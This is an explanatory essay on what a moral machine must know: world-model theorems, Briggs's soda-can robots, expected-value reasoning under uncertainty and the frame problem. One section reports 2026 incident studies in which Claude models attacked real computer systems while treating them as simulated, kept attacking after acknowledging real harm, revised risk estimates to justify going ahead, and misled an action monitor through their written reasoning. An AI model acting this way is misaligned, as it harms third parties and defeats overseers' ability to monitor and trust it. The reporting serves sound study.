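The robot's first move commits it to one of the two options. When k is 6, the first option has a 65% chance of success and the second 35%, so a perfect agent rings the bell to choose the first. When k is 7, the chances are 38% and 62%, so it flashes the lamp to choose the second. From the switch at 7, the investigator can work out that the door's true probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which adds to the error. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and result, she can reconstruct all the probabilities.

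Theorem 1 puts a limit on the error. The difference between the estimate and the true probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is √(0.5 / 9), or about 0.24, when n = 11. The estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74, which is too wide a range for a good model. When n = 101, the limit falls to √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.075. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of what is possible, but if it maintains that performance up to n = 1,001, the limit is still about 0.07.

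The limit on the error is loose for rare events. For P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, it is about 0.015, larger than the probability itself. The agent could meet the standard even if it acted as though the event were impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn such low-probability transitions. For a robot that handles medicines, though, a one-in-a-hundred chance of poisoning somebody is among the most important things to know.

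### Agents that look only one step ahead

According to Theorem 2, even a perfect agent need not encode a world model if its goals must come true immediately after its first action. Suppose a robot's goal is for a nurse to be on her way by the next step, and it can either ring a bell or send a message. It only has to identify which is more likely to work. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

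The proof is set in a world where every action has the same effects. All choices are then equally good, so any pattern of choices fits any value of P from 0 to 1, and an investigator can learn nothing about P from the choices.

The care robot in the medicine example also looks only one step ahead, but Theorem 2 doesn't show that it could do without probabilities. The theorem's agents only try to reach an acceptable state, while the care robot weighs a second dose against a missed one. To compare them by expected value, it needs to know how likely each is.

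### Randomising agents and hidden states

Two of the assumptions don't fit real robots well, because robots often randomise their actions and seldom observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For randomising agents, the standard is stricter and the error is larger. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the bell and the lamp would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's limit at depth 101 is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 before. At depth 11 it is about 0.59, which is useless, because guessing 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5.

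The same limit holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and even when every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive. It holds because the goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the door and push it again. Only the first decision, between the bell and the lamp, requires any knowledge. Cifuentes suggests that the result might not hold if the agent also had to be quick.

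The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, a perfect agent might not need to know the true probabilities.

Cifuentes also showed that an agent can be less general than Richens and colleagues assumed and still encode a model. Handling goals with just two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, is enough.

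### From the theorems to a moral machine

It is tempting to conclude that a machine which reliably produces good outcomes must be forecasting them. Spelled out, the argument would be something like this:

1. A machine that reliably brings about good outcomes is general in the sense of Richens and colleagues.
2. The choices of such an agent encode the transition probabilities of its world.
3. The machine consults the encoded model before it acts.
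4. The model includes whatever is morally important.
5. So the machine predicts the morally important consequences of its actions before it acts.

Richens and colleagues proved the second step for the environments they describe. The first, third and fourth steps are extra assumptions, and each is open to doubt.

**Generality.** A robot that always maximises Gips's weighted sum has one fixed goal, whereas the theorem is about agents that can pursue many. Harwood and colleagues calculated how much information the best policy for a single reward gives about the environment. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, it gives exactly n log m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. Describing such a world takes 1,900 separate probabilities, and 46 bits is roughly enough to record seven of them to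 two decimal places.

An investigator who can read the machine's internal numbers may learn more. Many model-free agents store Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each state. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, proved that if the world is finite and involves no chance, the Q-values for a single typical goal are enough to recover the whole model. If the world involves chance, their guarantee requires Q-values for at least as many goals as there are states.

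A defender of the first step could reply that a moral goal is unusually broad. A robot that serves many residents, each with her own wishes, has in effect many goals. This seems reasonable, but it matters what kind of goals they are. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, gives an example with two states and two actions. Let the states be a restless resident and a calm one, and let the robot either leave her alone or play music. These are the chances that she will be calm at the next step:

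| | Leave her alone | Play music |
|---|---|---|
| First model, resident restless | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| First model, resident calm | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Second model, resident restless | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Second model, resident calm | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In both models, music always makes calm more likely. A robot will therefore play music if it prefers her calm and not if it prefers her restless, whichever model is true and however strong the preference. Batra proves that the same actions are best in both models for every reward that depends only on the state. Gips's evaluation function is such a reward because it assigns a value to a situation. So a robot in this small world could always choose the best action under any such function and still have the wrong probabilities.

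Real agents are also good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (*World Models in Pieces*, 2026) proved that if an imperfect agent doesn't randomise and acts only on its goal and the present state, no fixed failure rate below 1 holds at every depth. They therefore check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, and note that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever they don't rely on.

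For a moral machine, some of the gaps may be deliberate. The robot's behaviour would reveal the probability that a hot drink scalds the resident only if the robot were good at goals such as scalding her on more than six trips out of ten, and a decent robot would refuse such goals. The theorem therefore guarantees least about the actions that a moral machine most needs to understand. It doesn't cover fatal accidents, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and death can't be reversed.

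Richens and colleagues say they proved that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A system can contain information without using it, just as a tree's rings encode past rainfall without the tree consulting them.

An agent could pass the investigator's test using a simple table. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and result. With fifty paired questions about each, the right first moves would fill a table of 100,000 entries, which is a small file. An agent with this table, and directions for getting from one state to another, would encode the probabilities to a fair accuracy without predicting anything. A table of answers to every possible goal would be far larger. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that could handle them all would probably have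 to work out its answers from something more compact, perhaps a model, but this is a plausible guess about engineering and not part of the proof.

The experiments also leave the question open. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered the probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average error fell from 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience, using goals of depth 10, to 0.031 with 10,000 steps and depth 600. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. But the agents were already model-based, so the experiments show that the method can find an existing model, not that agents without one acquire it.

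Letcher and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on that point, because they used agents that had learned Q-values without an explicit model. The researchers extracted a model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to only four goal positions, and the model was accurate enough to plan for particular speeds as well. The agent therefore had information that would have helped it with a new kind of goal. But the planning took place in the extracted model, so the result doesn't show that the agent consulted this information when it acted.

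A consequentialist may not mind how a machine reaches good results, since a criterion of rightness does not prescribe a decision procedure. The method matters more when circumstances change. A robot that uses a model can correct one probability and choose differently in every situation that depends on it, whereas a robot that uses a table needs a new entry for each of those situations. The theorem does not address this difference, because it assumes that the probabilities never change.

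A transition model predicts states, so it can predict only what those states record. Suppose a robot's designers describe the resident by her location, whether she is awake and whether she has taken her tablet. The robot could predict all of this perfectly and still not predict that she would feel humiliated when it reported her to the nurse. Zhu treats such selectiveness as normal because a model captures the properties that matter for its purpose.

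If a person's humiliation is part of the true state but the robot can't observe it, Cifuentes's extension helps only if the robot is good at goals that refer to the humiliation itself. Designers can more easily train a robot on what its sensors record, such as whether the person says she is fine. A robot could become very good at getting her to say so without its choices encoding anything about how she feels.

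## What must the machine know about the situation it is in?

Even perfect moral judgement goes wrong when the facts it relies on are wrong. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Gordon Briggs objected that the moral machines of the time were simply given the important facts, such as whether a soldier was surrendering. A real robot has to work these out from camera images and what people tell it.

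### The soda-can robot

To isolate the problem, Briggs imagined a robot whose ethics were trivial. It stands in a room with several towers of coloured soda cans and knows who owns the cans of each colour. It has one moral rule, which is that it is unethical to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to somebody who is absent, and the operator owns the others. A program can apply this rule perfectly, so if the robot does wrong, the fault must lie in the facts it feeds into the rule. (The rule is a prohibition, but a utilitarian robot would need the same facts.)

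The basic version, M1, refuses when the operator orders it to knock down the red tower of cans. The operator then steers it until it faces the tower and tells it to go straight, and M1 drives into the cans because it could not infer that moving forward would knock them down. A programmer can easily add that inference, but others are needed too. The red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. Each new ability, such as throwing things, requires more inferences. The ability to repaint towers would be especially awkward, because the robot tells who owns a tower by its colour.

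Briggs next supposes that the programmer has dealt with the movement commands and that the robot can learn from conversation. This robot, GI-1 (short for "gullible idiot"), believes everything the operator says. It refuses to drive into the red tower until the operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green.

GI-2 can check its own sensors, and it gives their readings priority over anything people say. The operator therefore changes his story and says that the former owner has given him the red tower. Although its sensors are working perfectly, GI-2 knocks the tower down, because no sensor can detect who owns it.

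The last version, GI/PS-1, adds a "paranoid skeptic" to the gullible idiot. Once the operator has ordered something unethical, the robot rejects everything he says. He can no longer trick it, but it also becomes useless to an honest user who forgets which tower belongs to whom and gives a forbidden order by accident. When he tries to explain the mistake, the robot rejects the explanation too.

Briggs concludes that, besides moral reasoning, a moral robot needs the ability to infer the morally important effects of its basic actions and the ability to infer what the people around it believe and intend. Briggs uses Daniel Dennett's story about three robots to link the difficulty of the first to the frame problem. In terms of Gips's list, M1 described its situation correctly but failed at prediction. The talking robots correctly predicted what driving forward would do, but were wrong about whose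 tower it was or what the operator meant.

A robot may also fail to recognise that anything moral is at stake. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that starts moving while a cat is sitting on it. The cat jumps off in fright and sprains its ankle. The robot never knows that it has hurt the cat, so it can't learn to avoid doing it again. Scheutz argues that any ordinary decision can become a moral one in this way, which makes it hard for a designer to list in advance when a robot should reason about ethics.

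### What the operator believes and wants

Briggs suggests that the robot should establish that the operator knows the rule, realises his order would bring down the forbidden tower, and still wants the order carried out before treating him as a wrongdoer. Often it can do this simply by objecting. When the operator tells it to go straight, the robot replies that this would knock down the red tower, and an operator who had only forgotten will apologise.

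People may lie when the machine questions them. Briggs admits that it is hard to judge people's trustworthiness from more of their own statements, and offers no complete solution. Briggs mentions one lead, research on doctors whose patients may be lying to get painkillers. The doctor considers several explanations of what the patient says, such as ignorance or bad intent, and tests them against the rest of the conversation.

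Probabilities let the robot partly believe what the operator says, rather than believing everything or nothing. The numbers here are invented. Before the operator speaks, the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that the red tower has become his. If it has, he would say so 90% of the time. If it hasn't, an honest operator would still say so 2% of the time because of a misunderstanding, while a trickster would say so 90% of the time.

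| What the robot thinks of the operator | Probability that the tower is his, once he has said so |
|---|---|
| Certainly honest | 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.019) = **70%** |
| 80% likely to be honest, otherwise a trickster | 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.186) = **19%** |
| Certainly a trickster | 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.855) = **5%** |

A known trickster's claim does not change the probability that it is true, because he would say the same thing either way. The robot should therefore ignore what he says rather than assume the opposite. A one-in-five chance that the speaker is a trickster is enough to remove most of the claim's effect on the probability. Unlike GI/PS-1, a robot that reasons this way can become less suspicious again, for instance when the operator withdraws an order as soon as he learns what carrying it out would do.

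### Probabilities over situations

A machine's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the situations it might be in. In the medicine example, the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the resident having taken her tablet and 0.3 to her not having taken it. These are the P(h) values in the expected-value formula. Keeping both possibilities is better than treating the likelier one as a fact. If the robot assumed she had taken the tablet, it would do nothing, which has an expected value of −3, compared with −2 for calling the nurse.

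Now only the belief changes. The robot looks at the tablet box, thinks it looks full, and lowers the probability that she has taken her tablet to 0.1.

| | Probability 0.7 that she has taken it | Probability 0.1 that she has taken it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt her | −11 | 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = **7** |
| Do nothing | −3 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = **−9** |
| Call a nurse | **−2** | **−2** |

Prompting is now the best option instead of the worst, although a second dose is as bad as before and as likely to follow a needless prompt. If the box looks full only because her daughter refilled it this afternoon, the robot will prompt her to take a second dose even though its moral calculation contains no mistake.

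### What it is worth to find out

At the original 0.7, the robot's best option is worth −2. Prompting her only when she needs it would be worth 3, before subtracting anything for the drawbacks of asking, so finding out for certain is worth up to 3 − (−2) = 5. The robot should ask only if the annoyance, delay and any other drawbacks it counts total no more than 5.

When the probability is 0.1, certainty is worth only 2, because the robot would usually be right to prompt her anyway. Its value is highest, at 8, when the probability is 0.4, because prompting her and calling the nurse are then equally good. Its value is lower at 0.5, even though the robot knows least about the tablet there.

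Evidence is seldom certain. Suppose that when she has taken the tablet, the robot's camera shows an empty slot 90% of the time, and when she has not, it still shows an empty slot 20% of the time, perhaps because the tablet has rolled into a corner. An empty slot raises the probability from 0.7 to about 0.91, and the robot does nothing. A full slot lowers it to about 0.23, and the robot prompts her. The expected value of looking first is

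0.06 × (−10) + 0.07 × (−20) + 0.24 × 10 = 0.4

where 0.06 is the chance of overlooking a missed dose, 0.07 the chance of prompting her needlessly, and 0.24 the chance of prompting her when she needs it. (In the remaining cases she has taken the tablet and the robot leaves her alone, which is worth 0.) Looking is therefore worth 2.4, about half as much as certainty. Evidence that could only move the probability to 0.5 or 0.75 would be worth nothing, because the robot would call the nurse in either case.

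Gathering information can also do harm. Scheutz describes a robotic military vehicle that is carrying wounded people when missing soldiers call it for help. It could make a detour to find out how strong the enemy is before deciding whether to attempt a rescue, but the detour would endanger the people on board. The care robot faces a milder version of this problem if it has to wake the resident to ask her.

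### Models that took the real world for a simulation

In 2026 several AI models broke into real computer systems because they misjudged their own situation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). All four happened during tests of the models' ability to attack computer systems. Each model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The evaluators had said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet.

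Claude Mythos 5 did the most serious damage. It published a malicious package in the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and then got into a real security company's database. It wrote throughout its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When real security scanners installed the package, the model took them for part of the exercise.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence, Anthropic's researchers showed each result it had received, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly treated the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had asked the original model the question, and in 27% of cases it did not address it. The evaluators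 had also told it that there was no internet, which gave it some reason for doubt. But in 72% of cases it described the results as simulated, and it never ran a systematic test to find out whether they were.

An unreleased research model ran lengthy tests but still concluded that it had found a complete replica of the internet. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be signs of a real system, while the original model judged 31% to be. Much later, the original model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. This may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of cases when Anthropic re-ran it from the same point.

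Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified its target as a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because its name was almost the same as the fictional company's. GI-2 had similarly detected the red tower correctly but been wrong about whose it was. In re-runs, more evidence that the company was real barely changed how often Opus 4.7 acted against it (from 69% of the time to 67%), while a notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%. When the researchers asked who exactly had given it permission, the model answered every time that no one had.

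The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, also mistook outside systems for part of the exercise. Before that, it had tried to give up, but the command for abandoning the task did not work.

Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it thought they were closer to operational failures, and that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September it had changed its mind, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model continues its task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had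 goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they did.

### How sure is sure enough?

A machine that is probably in a simulation may still have good reason to stop. Say that finishing the exercise is worth +10, that the harm done if the target is real is −1,000, and that stopping is worth 0. (These numbers are invented.) If q is the probability that the target is real, going ahead has an expected value of

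10 − 1,000q

which is positive only when q is below 1%. A machine that is 95% sure of being in a simulation should stop, because going ahead is worth 10 − 50 = −40. Language models do not necessarily calculate anything of the kind, but the sum gives a standard by which to judge them.

During a replay of the incident, the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, the model replied that 5% had been a lazy hedge and the real figure was 1 to 2% or less. It added that its next step was not yet the harmful one. With the invented values, 5% rules out going ahead, while a figure at the bottom of the new range would just permit it. Between the two answers, the model had received no new evidence about the target, only a question implying that its first estimate was a reason not to go ahead.

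We can use the same values to calculate how much it was worth to check whether the target was real. With a 5% chance that it was, a machine that found out for certain could finish the exercise in the 95% of cases where the target was simulated and stop in the rest, for an expected value of 9.5. Without checking, it should stop and get 0, so checking is worth almost as much as the whole task. But a machine that explains away every sign that the target is real gains nothing from checking, because no result would change what it does.

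### A wrong picture or wrong values?

One machine assigns a 0.5% chance to its target being real and counts the harm as −1,000, so going ahead is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Another machine puts the chance at 5% but counts the same harm as only −100, so it also gets 10 − 5 = 5. Both go ahead, but the first is overconfident and needs a better picture of its situation, while the second is callous and needs better values.

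One way to tell a mistaken belief from a fault in values is to change the evidence and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from the moment before it committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. That looks like a fault in its values. Yet when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never carried out the original plan, so it did give real harm some weight. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. When the model acknowledged that the target might be real, it may have meant a chance of less than 1%, in which case a mistaken belief could explain all these results.

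A separate incident makes that harder to accept. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the worst of these runs in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding more and more statements that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The more statements they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. With 16 statements, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3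 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the experiment, including two of OpenAI's, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said the attack would cause harm.

These models could describe their situation correctly when someone asked about it, but the description did not control what they did. A better situation model would not have been enough. (The experiment was itself a simulation, and the models sometimes suspected as much, so they may behave differently when the victim is real.)

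The mistakes in Mythos 5's reasoning also favoured the conclusion that the victim was simulated. The person's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the person was an AI. But a human programmer who used such assistants would have the same file, so it was no more informative than the trickster's claim about the red tower. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported this conclusion. Carelessness alone would probably have produced some errors that supported the opposite one.

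Part of this may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic points out that many of its training tasks take place in simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This would simply be a fault in the situation model, whose starting probability would be accurate during training but wrong elsewhere. It would not explain why Mythos 5 lowered its estimate when someone challenged it.

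Both were probably at fault, and one fault contributed to the other. The expected-value formula keeps P(h) and V(s) separate, and a machine should estimate how likely a situation is regardless of how much it values being in that situation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's drive to complete the task influenced its conclusions about its surroundings, though they call their evidence for the cause indirect. An Anthropic training experiment also suggests such an influence. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are impossible and reward a model only for accepting failure. A version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider range of tasks designed to teach such limits scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Rewarding the model for respecting limits apparently also made its reasoning less biased.

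Adding an evaluator does not solve the problem if the evaluator gets its facts from the machine it checks. Anthropic has a monitor, built on a different Claude model, that reviews records of its models' actions. When the company tried the monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the company removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

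## What is the frame problem, and how far has logic solved it?

A machine that has described its situation correctly still faces the frame problem. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) encountered it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* because they wanted a program that chose what to do by proving, in formal logic, that a plan would achieve its goal.

One of McCarthy and Hayes's test plans was to telephone somebody by looking up the number and then dialling it. They assumed that the caller had a telephone and a phone book, and that the other person was at home. They still couldn't prove that the plan would work, because nothing in these premises implied that the caller would still have a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person would still be at home. They had to add both facts by hand, a repair they called "quite ad hoc". McCarthy later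 defined the frame problem, in *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), as the problem of avoiding having to state everything that an action does not change.

### A cup and a locked door

McCarthy and Hayes used a notation called the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so a program stores only some facts about it. A fluent is a fact that can change from one situation to the next, such as whether it is raining. The term do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s.

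The notation can describe situations that never occur. McCarthy and Hayes give the example of Mr Smith, who is offered $250 for his car and decides not to sell it once he has worked out enough of what would happen if he did. A consequentialist machine needs this ability in order to consider actions it will never perform.

Suppose the care robot can move an object x to a place p, lock a door d and unlock a door d. Two fluents are enough to describe its world:

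- At(x, p, s): object x is at place p in situation s;
- Locked(d, s): door d is locked in situation s.

In the starting situation, S₀, the cup is in the kitchen and the front door is locked. The resident wants the door locked because a burglar got in last year.

At(cup, kitchen, S₀)
Locked(frontDoor, S₀)

The designer then writes an effect axiom for each action, where ¬ means "not":

At(x, p, do(move(x, p), s))
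Locked(d, do(lock(d), s))
¬Locked(d, do(unlock(d), s))

The robot considers moving the cup to the lounge, which would result in the situation S₁ = do(move(cup, lounge), S₀). We can prove from the first effect axiom that the cup will be in the lounge, but not that the front door will still be locked.

The robot cannot prove that it will. A conclusion follows from a set of premises only if it is true in every possible world where the premises are true. Imagine an odd house in which a thread runs from the cup to the lock, so that lifting the cup unlocks the door. Every premise above is true of that house. The robot cannot prove that the door will be unlocked either, since the premises are also true of ordinary houses. If an unlocked door counts as −50 in its evaluation function, the robot has no way of telling whether bringing the tea costs 50 or nothing. (It cannot even prove that the cup has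 left the kitchen, because nobody has told it that an object can be in only one place.)

The obvious repair is to state that moving things does not unlock doors:

Locked(d, s) → Locked(d, do(move(x, p), s))

This is a frame axiom. It means that a door that is locked before the robot moves something is still locked afterwards. One such axiom is not a problem, but a robot would need an enormous number of them, because most actions do not change most fluents. Lespérance (2024), in *Reasoning about Actions in the Situation Calculus*, observes that an object keeps its colour when somebody opens a door, uses the phone or elects a new British prime minister.

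McCarthy and Hayes calculated that n actions and m fluents might require mn statements about what each action leaves unchanged. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents could therefore need up to 100,000. If each action changes five fluents, there are 500 effects and 99,500 non-effects to write down. Writing one non-effect a minute, eight hours a day, would take a designer more than 200 working days. Each new action would require another 995 non-effects.

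Many of the statements would also be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a rule that moving an object does not change its colour, which fails when somebody moves the object into a pot of paint. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* points out that other people's actions can also make such statements false. If the resident's daughter is visiting, she may unlock the front door while the robot is carrying the cup.

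### The STRIPS convention

A group at the Stanford Research Institute soon needed a practical answer for a real robot. It was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator that pushed boxes between rooms, and its builders called it Shakey because its television camera shook when it moved. Its planning program, which Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described, stored the present situation as a list of facts. It used logic to answer questions about a single situation, but not to work out how one situation led to the next. For that, each action had a precondition and two further lists. For moving an object x from place m to place n, they might be:

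- **Precondition:** At(x, m)
- **Delete list:** At(x, m)
- **Add list:** At(x, n)

To predict the result of moving the cup, the program deletes the fact that the cup is in the kitchen and adds the fact that it is in the lounge. It leaves every other fact on the list unchanged, so it does not have to prove that the front door is still locked. The designer of the larger robot would have to write down only the 500 changes.

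Two decades later, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, and said that many years passed before anyone made its ideas precise. STRIPS assumed that actions happened one at a time and took no time, and that nothing changed unless the plan changed it. Lespérance adds that the method works only if the program knows the initial state completely. The care robot that gave a probability of 0.7 to the resident having taken her tablet could not use this method, because a fact is either on the list or not.

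Shakey's actions often turned out differently from the prediction, so Fikes and Nilsson added a monitor. After each step, it checked whether the facts that the rest of the plan depended on were true, and had the program plan again if necessary. This is a sensible way to catch mistaken predictions, but only those that endanger the plan. A plan to serve tea doesn't depend on the front door being locked, so if carrying the cup somehow unlocked it, such a monitor would never check the lock, and the robot would finish serving the tea.

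### Default reasoning and the Yale shooting problem

Logicians wanted a principle that would justify leaving the rest of the list unchanged. The natural candidate is the rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary, known as the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express such a rule because adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion that has already been proved. Someone who has proved that the cup stays white must still accept the proof after learning about the pot of paint.

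Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion. McCarthy's version uses a predicate AB, for "abnormal". A fact is abnormal with respect to an action if the action makes it false. All other facts persist. The program considers only worlds with no more abnormality than the premises require, and accepts whatever is true in all of them. Nothing in the premises implies that moving a cup unlocks the front door, so the robot concludes that the door stays locked.

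Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this approach on a story that became known as the Yale shooting problem. A man is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and shoots him. The premises state that loading makes the gun loaded, and that shooting a man with a loaded gun kills him, which is abnormal with respect to his being alive. They do not mention any effect of waiting. Anyone who reads the story concludes that the man dies, but two different worlds pass the test:

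| | Intended world | Unintended world |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The only abnormality | the shot ends his life | waiting unloads the gun |

Each world contains a single abnormality, and removing it would contradict the premises. A reasoner reaches the intended world by starting at the beginning and assuming that everything is normal for as long as possible. The gun stays loaded through the wait, so the shot must kill the man. Starting at the end and assuming that the shot changes nothing leads to the unintended world, where the man survives because the gun must have become unloaded during the wait.

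The program can accept only what is true in both worlds, that the man is either alive or dead after the shot. A machine using this logic could not tell whether pulling the trigger would kill somebody. Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in two other logics of the same kind, one by Raymond Reiter and one that McDermott had helped to develop, so the failure was not specific to McCarthy's formulation.

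Yoav Shoham proposed preferring worlds in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which rules out the gun that unloads itself. Vladimir Lifschitz modified McCarthy's method to express the same preference. Hanks and McDermott accepted that this gave the right answer for the shooting, but objected that the answer now came entirely from the preference, which people had chosen because they already knew the right answer. They also noted that the preference might not suit a longer story. If years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to doubt that the gun was still loaded.

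The preference can also mislead a robot that is trying to explain what has already happened. Suppose the front door was locked at ten in the evening and the robot finds it unlocked at seven the next morning. If the robot assumes that changes happen as late as possible, it will conclude that somebody unlocked the door just before seven and that the resident was safe all night, though nothing else in the evidence supports this.

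### Reiter's successor state axioms

Reiter published a different solution in 1991, which he called "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the paper's title. It uses classical logic and builds on earlier work by Edwin Pednault, Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert. Lespérance sets it out in three steps.

First, the designer takes each fluent F in turn and collects all the ways in which an action can change it. Let γ⁺ be the condition under which action a makes F true, and γ⁻ the condition under which it makes F false. Next, the designer assumes that these collections are complete. If a door that was locked is now unlocked, one of the listed ways of unlocking it must be the reason. Finally, the designer combines everything into one successor state axiom for the fluent:

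F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here ↔ means "exactly when", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The fluent is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For the locks, the axiom is

Locked(d, do(a, s)) ↔ a = lock(d) ∨ (Locked(d, s) ∧ a ≠ unlock(d))

The robot can now substitute the action of moving the cup to the lounge into the axiom. Moving the cup is a different action from locking the front door, so the first half of the right-hand side is false. But the front door was locked in S₀, and moving the cup is also a different action from unlocking it, so the second half is true. The door is therefore locked in S₁, and the robot needed no frame axiom about cups to prove this. It can use a similar axiom for At to prove that the cup is no longer in the kitchen.

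The Yale story also comes out right:

Loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ Loaded(s)
Alive(do(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

The gun is loaded after the loading and is still loaded after the wait, so the man is dead after the shot. The default logics left open whether waiting might unload the gun. With Reiter's method, the designer has already excluded this by omitting waiting from the axiom.

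The larger robot needs one successor state axiom for each of its 1,000 fluents and one axiom for each of its 100 actions, stating when the action is possible. That makes 1,100 axioms, compared with 99,500 statements of non-change. Most of them are short, because the length of a successor state axiom depends on how many actions affect the fluent, and 500 effects spread over 1,000 fluents average half an action per fluent.

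Compact axioms are not always quick for a program to use. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) distinguishes the representational frame problem of writing the axioms compactly, which successor state axioms solve, from the inferential frame problem of computing what stays the same. To find out whether the front door is locked after 2,000 actions, a program might apply the axiom for locks 2,000 times. If it keeps an up-to-date description of the house instead, it has to check 1,000 axioms after every action, although only five fluents have changed. STRIPS is quicker here because it processes only the facts on its lists. Thielscher's fluent calculus uses axioms that describe how an action updates the whole state, so that unaffected facts carry over together.

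### Harm through a side effect

The door example is easy because moving a cup changes only the cup's location. Many actions also have indirect effects through the things they change, and the problem of representing these effects is called the ramification problem.

Suppose the resident depends on an oxygen concentrator, a machine that runs from an extension lead. The robot wants to vacuum the carpet and considers unplugging the lead to free the socket. Its designer has recorded that unplugging the lead makes it unplugged, and has written this axiom for the concentrator:

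Running(do(a, s)) ↔ (a = switchOn ∧ PluggedIn(s)) ∨ (Running(s) ∧ a ≠ switchOff)

The designer remembered that the concentrator needs power to start, but forgot that it needs power to keep running. According to the axiom, only switching the concentrator off can stop it. The robot can therefore prove that the resident will still have her oxygen after it unplugs the concentrator.

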